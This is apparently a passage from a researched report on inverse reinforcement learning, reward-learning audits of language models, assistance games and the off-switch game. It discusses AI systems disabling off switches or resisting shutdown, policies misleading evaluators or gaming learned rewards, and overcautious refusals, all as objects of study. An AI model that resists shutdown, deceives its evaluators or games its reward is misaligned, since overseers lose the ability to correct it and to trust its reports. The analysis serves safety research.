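| Indifferent | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Do nothing |

Her friends would probably choose a reading that is not in the table. They would say that she would rather not eat cake, usually acts sensibly, and gives in when it is in front of her. Further observation does not rule out any of the three simple readings. If she refuses cake the next day, refusing has the higher reward that day under the rational reading, the lower reward under the anti-rational one, and is another of her habits under the indifferent one.

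The premise about simplicity needs the most support. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward generates the behaviour, so no pairing of the two can be much simpler than the behaviour. A few fixed lines of code can also turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three readings. In the rational reading, for example, the reward is 1 point for whatever Maya would do and nothing for anything else. All three readings are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.

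The friends' reading contains more information because it separates Maya's mistakes from her considered choices. It is likely to need a longer program, so a rule that favours simplicity would count against it.

Maximum-entropy IRL rules out an anti-rational expert only by assuming that experts choose better answers more often. An expert who chose better answers less often, and whose rewards had the opposite signs, would produce the same 70/20/10 split of answers.

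An observer can rule out some explanations of Maya's behaviour by assuming that she is somewhat rational. People do this whenever they interpret one another, and hardly anyone would seriously consider that Maya always chooses what she likes least. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that the observer needs assumptions that the behaviour cannot supply, and that some assumptions are much more reasonable than others. But a general assumption that people act fairly well is not enough to determine whether this slice of cake was a treat or a lapse.

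Another reply is to model particular errors. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred preferences from agents with false beliefs or a weakness for immediate rewards. For example, someone sets off for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. With a model that allows for temptation, a researcher can explain the stop without concluding that the person prefers doughnuts on reflection. But the researcher has to list the possible errors in advance, and any error missing from the list will look like a preference.

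Rohin Shah and colleagues tested in 2019 whether a neural network could learn the planner from data instead. This still required further assumptions, so they either supplied some tasks with known rewards or assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Learning the planner gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, the learned planner was only approximate, and using it in place of an exact one lost far more accuracy than learning gained.

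Other kinds of feedback can also help, such as Maya saying the next morning that she wished she had refused the cake. Her statement is behaviour too, and interpreting it requires an assumption about how honestly and accurately people report their wishes. But that assumption is separate from the assumption that people act well at parties, so a reward that explains both her actions and her statements has more support than one that explains only her actions.

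### When the assumed model of behaviour is wrong

An IRL method needs a behavioural model, a rule for how behaviour depends on reward. Joar Skalse, in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, argues that every such model will be partly wrong, because a complete account of how people act on their preferences would amount to a solution to general intelligence. If the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model, a roughly accurate model of human behaviour may be enough. Otherwise, he thinks researchers should probably give up on IRL.

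He also explains that the answer matters because IRL is the only method of learning rewards that doesn't need anyone to label the data, so far more data is available for it than for RLHF.

Skalse and Alessandro Abate had already worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. They studied optimal agents, agents that choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and agents that follow the maximum-entropy rule. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

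An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward. Suppose a person discounts the future by a factor of 0.98 a week, while the observer assumes 0.99. If the person is indifferent between one point now and a certain benefit 100 weeks from now, the benefit must be worth 1/0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 7.5 points, but the observer infers 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. At 500 weeks, the true value is about 24,000 points and the inferred value about 150. An error of one percentage point in the discount factor therefore makes the inferred reward too low by a factor of about 160, and that factor grows with the delay.

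A small change in noisy behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. If an expert chooses answer A over answer B 50.5 per cent of the time, maximum-entropy IRL assigns A a reward 0.02 higher than B's. If a slight distraction lowers the figure to 49.5 per cent, B's reward is 0.02 higher. A policy trained to maximise the reward would always give A in the first case and always give B in the second, because the size of the difference does not affect which answer it chooses.

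Some of Skalse and Abate's results are more favourable. If the observer only needs to know the best action in each state, the exponential rule works for any demonstrator whose most frequent action is the best one, even if the exact frequencies are quite wrong. The results that rule out safety are also about the worst case, showing that a small error can ruin a reward but not that it usually does. The route-finding reward in Google Maps improved recommendations even though no driver follows the assumed rule exactly, but it was used on the same roads and for the same kind of trip as the data it was learned from.

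### Recovering a known reward from a language model

Researchers cannot observe a person's true reward, so they have nothing to check an inferred one against. They can test IRL on a language model instead, by training the model on a known reward and then using IRL to infer that reward from the model's responses, without access to the original. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this with two small Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They wanted to use IRL as an auditing tool to show what RLHF had taught a model to pursue.

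The known reward came from a classifier that scored text for toxicity, and RLHF trained the models to avoid toxic text. The researchers then treated non-toxic text as the expert's behaviour and toxic text as the behaviour before training. They froze the language model, added a single layer that turned its internal representation of a text into a score, and trained that layer to score non-toxic text higher. The loss was steeper when a toxic text scored higher than a non-toxic one.

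Joselowitz and colleagues tested the inferred rewards on 500 human-labelled sentences, half of them toxic. They report that the rewards classified 84 per cent correctly for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, but an appendix's breakdown by sentence type implies accuracies of about 75 and 85 per cent. The smaller model's reward correctly classified 99 per cent of the non-toxic sentences but only half of the toxic ones.

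An auditor wants to know which reward trained the model, including that reward's mistakes, and accuracy on human labels does not measure this either. The larger model's inferred reward did less well when compared with the true reward model, agreeing with its verdict on 72 per cent of the test sentences. Calling every sentence non-toxic would have produced agreement on about 64 per cent.

In more than half of the disagreements, the inferred reward was right about the sentence and the true reward model was wrong. That is good for a toxicity filter but bad for an audit, which should reproduce the true reward model's mistakes. The training data may explain this result, because each training step used sentences from a labelled collection of 1,500, half toxic and half not, to represent perfect demonstrations. A reward fitted to such sentences can learn what people call toxic without learning what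 the true reward model rewarded.

When RLHF had barely changed the 70-million-parameter model, the inferred reward classified every sentence as non-toxic, for an accuracy of 50 per cent. The corresponding reward for the larger model identified 18 per cent of the toxic sentences. Joselowitz and colleagues present these results as a way to detect poor RLHF. The results also mean that this kind of IRL can find a goal only if training has visibly changed the model's behaviour.

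The ambiguity of IRL also appeared among 60 versions of the smaller model's reward saved during training. Eight performed similarly well but distributed their scores differently. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this an advantage because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is a drawback for an auditor, because the model was trained on one reward and the data do not show which version is closest to it.

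The researchers also trained new models on the inferred rewards. The share of toxic continuations from the 70-million-parameter model fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, while training on the true reward lowered it to 6.7 per cent. It rose to 16.5 per cent with the reward from the failed RLHF run. The results for the larger model are less informative, because even the true reward lowered its rate only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent.

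### Later audits

Researchers from the same group at Imperial College London published two follow-ups in 2025. Both fitted rewards to pairs of responses, one from the model before RLHF and one from after, so their evidence is closer to what a real auditor would have.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, gave extra weight to pairs that the current reward gets wrong or barely separates. They reasoned that these hard pairs rule out more rewards than easy pairs, which fit many. They compared the inferred rewards with the true one using STARC, a distance that ignores differences in scale or an added constant. The version they used runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones.

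| Method (maximum entropy) | Score on toxicity labels (F1, higher is better) | Distance from true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Extra weight on pairs with small or wrong margins | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Extra weight on errors identified from true labels | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The version that best predicted the labels was further from the true reward than standard IRL was, although the paper's text claims the opposite. The version that came closest to the true reward found its errors using true labels, which an auditor investigating an unknown goal would not have.

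Patel and colleagues also prove that their added constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, and infer that the recovered reward can be no further from the true one than it would be without them. This holds only if the true reward satisfies the new constraints. Otherwise, the method excludes it. In practice, training a model on the recovered rewards still reduced its toxicity to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the true reward.

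In the other follow-up, *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. They divided the pairs into five rounds, updated the distribution after each, and used its average as the reward for training Llama-3.2-1B. With the reward from the first round, the model cheated by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-sentence to avoid toxic words. With the rewards from later rounds, it stayed fluent and reduced toxicity about as much as with the true reward. This is direct evidence that an ambiguous reward can be dangerous to optimise even if it fits the data.

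The distribution does not show whether the assumptions behind it are right. Bou and colleagues measured ambiguity by the spread of the distribution, which narrowed with every round, but more data will usually narrow it even if the behavioural model is wrong. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between uncertainty and a response's distance from the training data. Most of this correlation follows from the arithmetic, because their reward is a weighted sum of features with uncertain weights. On a harder goal, helpfulness, the inferred reward picked out the trained model's response in about 73 per cent of pairs, and moving from a 1-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one raised the figure by less than half a percentage point.

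Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested recovery more directly, using Llama-2-7B and five known reward models. For each prompt they mixed one response from the model after RLHF with four from the model before it, and trained a network to score the odd one out highest. If RLHF has reached its theoretical optimum, the score that does this best equals

r(x, y)/β = log(π_after(y|x)/π_before(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

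The term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the network compares them. This is the implicit reward that a policy and its reference model define, but the method needs only samples from the two models and produces a separate network.

The recovered rewards ranked responses much like the true rewards did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89, and agreed with them on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results section gives it as the maximum.) New policies trained on the recovered rewards were also hard to tell from the originals. GPT-4 preferred the new policy's response in 46 to 49 per cent of decisions.

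DPO trained on the same two sets of responses reproduced the original policy slightly better, without an explicit reward. Matching the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the reward, and the correlations are the more important result.

Beigi and colleagues then looked for faults in the recovered reward. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the reward network's last layer is linear, they could calculate how much each feature added to the reward. They flagged features that added unusually large amounts on known examples of reward hacking, which is high-scoring behaviour that misses the point of the task. In a model that had learned to write at length, they found 22 such features, including ones for restatement and unnecessary caveats.

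Penalising the flagged features reduced an overcautious model's refusals of harmless requests from 23 to 8 per cent, while its refusals of harmful requests rose from 90 to 91 per cent. However, the method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so it can explain and repair a problem that someone has already noticed but is unlikely to uncover one that nobody suspects.

The table sets these audits side by side. Their measures differ, so the figures are not directly comparable.

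| Audit | Largest model in the main tests | What the inferred reward had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 410 million parameters | True reward's verdict on a sentence | 72% agreement |
| Patel and colleagues | 410 million | True reward's scores | Distance of 0.63 to 0.85 for the new method |
| Bou and colleagues | 8 billion | Choice of the trained model's response (helpfulness) | 73% accuracy |
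| Beigi and colleagues | 7 billion | True reward's ranking of responses | Correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 |

Rewards are much easier to infer from a language model's behaviour than from a person's, because the model's trainers know, at least approximately, how its reward relates to its behaviour, and an auditor can sample as many responses as the budget allows. The inferred rewards still contain errors, which suggests that rewards inferred from people would be even less accurate.

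The three later audits also require the pre-RLHF model, which a developer has but an outside auditor of a commercial model often does not. Comparing the models before and after RLHF shows only what RLHF changed, so a goal the model acquired in pre-training and kept through RLHF would not appear in the recovered reward.

### What labellers see and believe

RLHF shares several of these problems. A labeller who always chose the worse response would produce data that fit a reversed reward perfectly, and only an assumption about labellers rules this out. The Bradley–Terry formula is also a behavioural model. Skalse points out that RLHF assumes that labels reflect the underlying reward apart from random noise, so errors in that assumption can distort the learned reward, as they can in IRL.

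Comparisons have practical advantages over recorded behaviour. The developer knows which responses the labeller considered and can include pairs with known answers to catch careless or confused labellers. The developer can also choose new pairs to distinguish between reward functions that fit the existing comparisons, which resembles Amin and Singh's choice of environments. Recorded behaviour offers far more data, but the observer usually cannot choose the situations in which people act.

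RLHF is most vulnerable when the labeller misunderstands what the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it. The evaluators approved, and their feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré also cite more recent work which found that language models can mislead people with limited time or expertise into overrating answers and programs.

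*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happens leads a policy to make its performance look better than it is, or to put effort into impressing the evaluator. The paper also shows in simple examples that a developer who knows what the evaluator believes can learn more from the same feedback.

Lang and Forré develop this remedy. They describe behaviour by features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and assume that a person values behaviour by adding up the features, each multiplied by its worth:

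true value = Σ (actual strength of the feature) × (worth of the feature),

feedback = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (worth of the feature).

Suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 1 and a hand in front of the ball at 0. The robot puts its hand in front of the ball, and the evaluator, believing that it has grasped the ball, gives feedback of 1. Ordinary RLHF credits that point to putting the hand in front of the ball. A developer who knows what the evaluator believed can credit it to grasping instead, and so use the mistaken approval as evidence of what the evaluator values.

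Some ambiguity can remain even if the developer knows the labeller's beliefs exactly. Suppose a labeller believes that any program that passes its tests does its job, and she gives such programs 10 points. In her beliefs, passing the tests and doing the job always occur together, so the points could belong to either feature or be split between them. All these rewards fit her feedback, but they give different scores to a program that passes the tests by altering them. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the labeller's beliefs cover the combinations of features that can actually occur. In this example, it would help to show her a program that passes its tests but fails at its job, in a way that lets her see both facts.

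Their work is theoretical and includes no experiments with human labellers. It assumes that people can report their values directly, and they concede that no developer could specify a person's beliefs precisely. They suggest that a large AI model's internal features might be rich enough to stand in for the person's own concepts. The developer would then need a model that can represent the person's actual beliefs, but would not have to describe those beliefs exactly.

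Demonstrators can hold false beliefs too. An expert who wrongly thinks a drug is safe will recommend it, and IRL will treat the recommendation as something she wants. Her mistake does not depend on the AI, whereas a policy trained by RLHF earns more reward whenever it finds a new way to make a labeller overrate it. Learning the reward from demonstrations removes that incentive to mislead people, but the policy can still exploit the learned reward, as happened when PARED's frozen discriminators rewarded ever longer responses.

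## Assistance games and uncertainty about what people want

A machine that treats a learned reward as correct will act on any errors in it. Russell and his colleagues proposed a design in which the machine acts on behalf of a person whose reward it never fully knows. Everything the person does, including reaching for the off switch, is then evidence about that reward.

### A shared reward that only the person knows

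*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in inferring a person's reward and giving it to a robot. If the person wants coffee in the morning, a robot that adopted her reward would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. IRL also assumes that she acts as efficiently as she would alone, so it doesn't account for teaching, such as showing the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

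Cooperative IRL is the best-known kind of assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ represents what the person cares about. Both know the formula and the initial probability of each value of θ, but only the person knows the actual value. The robot updates its probabilities for θ by watching what the person does.

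The robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, and only its beliefs about that reward change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to remember only these beliefs and the current state to act optimally. They also proved that once the robot can learn nothing more, it should maximise the average of the rewards it still considers possible.

### Why a person may teach

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example that shows why a person can benefit from teaching a robot what she wants. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

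Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, the robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 in her own turn and gains 4.1 in the robot's.

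In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. If she considered just her own turn, she would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. Plain IRL assumes that people consider just their own turn, so a robot that uses it will misjudge people who are trying to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning where to go on a grid. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the instructive one visited both good areas. Across 500 random rewards, the robot learned more from instructive demonstrations than from expert ones and performed better afterwards. An algorithm produced both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would give instructive ones.

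Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve assistance games, and the solutions to larger problems also included teaching. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of games in which teaching can resolve the robot's uncertainty in one step. For example, if two first moves suit a building task equally well, a person can choose the one that shows the robot her goal. A robot that assumes she is only doing the task cannot learn from that choice.

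### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. Their robot is considering an action. It can act immediately without consulting the person, or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

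Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

on average. If she always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The difference of 3.2 is the average loss she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person is rational and the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, the robot does strictly better by waiting than by acting or switching itself off.

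People make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 8 = 6 − 9.2p.

This is more than 2.8 only while p is below about 0.35. Above that, the robot does better by acting without permission. A designer would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

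In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that made it defer more but achieve less, and it lost more when it had more actions to choose from. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences*, Hadfield-Menell compared an overly deferential system to Clippy, the Microsoft Word assistant that kept offering help and went away when users declined. He expects companies to avoid selling assistants that ask too often, even if asking is safer.

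The game also assumes that the person knows at least as much about the action as the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that private information can give the robot new reasons to disable its switch. For example, if only the robot has seen a test result showing that the action is safe, it may expect the person to stop a good action by mistake.

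### When the machine no longer needs to ask

The machine has less incentive to defer as it learns. The table shows the same calculation for an action worth +10 or −8 as the machine becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring pays if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
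| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

Hadfield-Menell accepted this in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he said that a system that starts out with an incentive to accept human control should be expected to lose it over time. People lose little from this if the system is right to be confident about what they want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, is concerned with unjustified confidence, which he and his colleagues call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to pursue this approach.

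In this argument, the machine can also disable the switch, gather more evidence and then decide. If it could learn the action's true value without any loss, this option would be worth 6 in the original example, as much as deferring to a person who never makes mistakes and more than deferring to one who does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves pointed out this gap in *The Off-Switch Game*, where the person's decision is the machine's only source of information.

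Learning more does not help if the machine's prior, its initial set of probabilities, leaves out what people want. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that considers only rewards for making paperclips in people's favourite colour. At first it can learn the colour from people, but once it finds out that the colour is red, it fills the universe with red paperclips. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

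Russell replied that such an AI is certain of a terrible reward, which could happen only if its designers gave every better reward a probability of zero. He also argued that a small omission might be tolerable. If the closest reward in the prior gave people 99.9 per cent of the achievable value, they would probably still be much better off than they would be through their own efforts. Continuing to observe is also not always safe. A machine that uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line while it learns cannot be sure that people would allow this, so it still has a reason to ask.

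Yudkowsky answered that the machine can stop asking before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, and then acts on the average of the reward functions that are still possible. He expects that average to be far from human values for any prior that people currently know how to write down. With a perfect prior, the machine would do what people want, but it would still not let them correct it.

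Russell's 99.9 per cent refers to the value people would receive, not to how similar two rewards look. Rewards that agree in ordinary situations can favour very different actions elsewhere, so a designer cannot easily tell whether an omission would cost people only a little value. An off switch is most useful when the machine wrongly judges that shutdown would make people worse off, and uncertainty within a faulty prior does not guarantee that the machine will defer in that case. A supporter of assistance games could still argue that resisting shutdown does no harm when the prior includes the true reward and the machine's judgment is correct.

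### Faults in the reward or the prior

Ordinary programming errors can remove a machine's incentive to defer even before it has learned much. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ, and the robot can learn it from her orders.

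In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no order can change its choice. In half of those cases, or 5 per cent overall, the true value is −50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Even with the best possible outcome in every other case, the average is about −1. An off switch does not help, because the faulty robot ignores a shutdown order for the same reason it ignores other orders.

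Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the average to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it takes the other action, so she gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one. However, a faulty robot will avoid situations in which the shutdown order works if it can.

Carey considered compensating the robot for the reward it would lose by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the switch had a slight drawback but failed when avoiding it had a slight benefit. He concluded that designers need a small, separate shutdown module with verifiable code that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. He thought this could be compatible with cooperative IRL. His examples show that such failures are possible but not how often they would occur.

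In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Russell and their colleagues studied a different fault. A robot obeys too rarely if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and too often if the model includes irrelevant features. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model. They also propose that the robot check whether its model fits the person's early orders, and defer to her if it does not.

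Carey objects that the check can fail if the model is faulty. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the person's choices perfectly, pass the check, and then repeatedly take the bad action.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether people have a reward function, or utility function, for the machine to learn. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it argues that if some human values cannot be measured on a common scale, no true utility function exists. A machine that is uncertain about which utility function a person has may still assume that she has one, and a broader prior over utility functions would not remove that assumption.

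### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. They share a reward, gaining one point for each block they correctly place or remove and losing one for each mistake. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

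Assistants trained with PPO, the RL algorithm common in RLHF, built only 0 to 7 per cent of the house, depending on the version. Early in training most of their attempts were wrong, so they learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The assistant trains with a simulated person. For this simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour and chose one that combines planning with imitation of five human players.

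They compared the resulting assistant with two others. One was trained to predict a builder's actions, like an autocomplete tool, and the other was the same model after SFT on an expert assistant's behaviour. All three worked with the simulated person on new houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | Not applicable |
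| Pre-trained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the SFT assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks and it removed others like them.

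The experiment does not show that assistance games are better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full RLHF pipeline. They explain that labellers would struggle to judge individual moves, such as stepping left instead of up. The SFT assistant also learned from only nine sessions with the expert, whereas AssistanceZero could practise extensively with the simulated person.

AssistanceZero also bears on the exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten had suggested that nobody knew how to make modern AI systems play assistance games, and Russell had pointed to AlphaZero as evidence that search and learning could be combined. AssistanceZero combined them for an assistance game, but its training environment contained the plan of every house and could score each block exactly. Yudkowsky had already agreed that training can work for simple goals in a well-defined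 artificial environment, but he doubted that it would work for goals in the outside world, where developers have no such plan.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn near-optimal policies over repeated interactions.

### Versions for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to apply assistance games to language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions because its reward would depend on the whole conversation rather than a single reply.

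Standard cooperative IRL assumes that a person has one fixed goal from a known set. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out that people revise their goals as they talk. A user may first ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must contain no dairy. Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose possible sets of goals, compare them in pairs and discard unlikely ones. They report that in shopping, household and coding tasks, GOOD matched simulated users' intentions better than agents without explicit goal tracking. The method is not guaranteed to find the best action.

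In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) focus on when an assistant should ask a question. Their method, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of what the user might mean. It simulates the answers to possible questions, estimates how much each answer would improve its next action, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if that makes asking better than acting at once.

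Suppose an assistant is 70 per cent sure that a user wants a chocolate cake and otherwise expects her to want vanilla. The right cake is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and answering a question costs her 1. Ordering chocolate immediately is worth 7 on average, while asking first is worth 9. But if she can correct a wrong order at a cost of 1, ordering immediately is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 9.7,

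because she has to step in only 30 per cent of the time.

On a household planning benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of simulated users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked. It requires no training because the language model makes these estimates during use, so whether deploying it would count as adopting IRL depends on the definition of adoption.

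### What standard RLHF leaves out

The reward model in standard RLHF does not represent how uncertain its scores are or which of several goals a particular user might have. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rating single replies discourages an assistant from asking questions, because a question rarely looks as helpful as an answer.

An assistance game also removes RLHF's incentive to mislead labellers, because the reward depends on the person's actual goal. However, a developer who trains a language model this way still has to measure success. Laidlaw and colleagues outline a method in which another language model measures it, but the assistant could learn to fool that model instead. For programming tasks, they suggest tests the user cannot see, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user has not noticed.

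Current assistants can already ask clarifying questions, request permission and change course when a user corrects them. An assistance game would encourage these behaviours, but a model can learn them without estimating what the user wants or how useful a question would be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents did not adapt their questions well to the situation and asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that language-model agents often make confident assumptions early in a conversation and fail to recover from them.

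## What would count as a significant, publicly known component

People who agree on all the facts about how a developer trained a language model can still disagree about whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a "significant, publicly known component" of its alignment. To settle this, they need a test for each part of the phrase. They also need to choose between the broad and narrow readings of IRL, because the tests measure a method's role and how well it is documented, not whether the method counts as IRL.

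### Component

A component is a step that a developer uses to train a deployed system, select its outputs or check it, so research prototypes do not count. PARED, the eight-feature reward from Wiliński and colleagues, improved a research model with 3 billion parameters, but that does not make it a component of any assistant on the market.

Selecting outputs includes reranking, which means choosing the response with the highest reward from several candidates. It would also include a method for estimating what a user means and deciding whether the assistant should ask a question, if a developer built such a method into a product. Checking includes audits that infer a finished model's objective.

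"In use" needs a date, because developers replace their methods. It also needs a minimum scale, so that a hobbyist's chatbot would not be enough. One possible threshold comes from *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list of questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned. It defines a leading laboratory as one that has, within the last two years, carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest up to that time. If the largest run used 10²⁷ operations, a run of 10²⁵ would qualify. Developers do not always publish these figures, so naming the companies in advance is simpler.

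### Significant

A step is significant if the developer names it as a main stage, or if removing it measurably changes aligned behaviour.

An outsider can apply the test of naming by reading what the developer publishes. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese family of models, describes two stages after pre-training. The developer first trains separate expert models in areas like mathematics, coding and instruction following. It then merges them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and teacher models score them. On-policy distillation is clearly a main stage here, while a method that a developer mentions only in a list of experiments would not be.

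The developer has to describe the operation but need not call it IRL. A developer might write, "We trained a reward model to tell expert answers from our model's answers", which is IRL on the narrow reading. Conversely, a paper can have IRL in its title even though its method learns only from comparisons.

The removal test is more direct but harder to carry out. The developer trains the system with and without the step and compares the results. PARED passes this test on its research model, which did better with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by PARED than with SFT alone.

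The result can depend on which behaviour the developer measures. In one test conversation written for children, a user asks how to use a pipe as a weapon and then how to use an animal as one. The original model returned to suggesting ways to fight with the pipe. The SFT model refused and recommended talking to a trusted adult. The PARED-trained model also refused, but suggested physical activities, writing things down and learning about self-defence safely. A count of harmful answers would show no difference between the SFT and PARED models, but a judge who cares about helpfulness might prefer the PARED model. The developer should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

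The result also depends on what replaces the missing step. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares several ways of recommending routes, counting a route as correct only if it exactly matches the one the driver took. Worldwide, 42.8 per cent of driving routes matched using travel times and hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, compared with 49.6 per cent using a reward learned by IRL. But in a smaller set of cities, the paper's own IRL algorithm beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4 per cent. Google would therefore lose little by switching to another form of IRL, but much more by returning to hand-tuned penalties. A test of whether IRL is significant should replace it with the best available method that does not use IRL.

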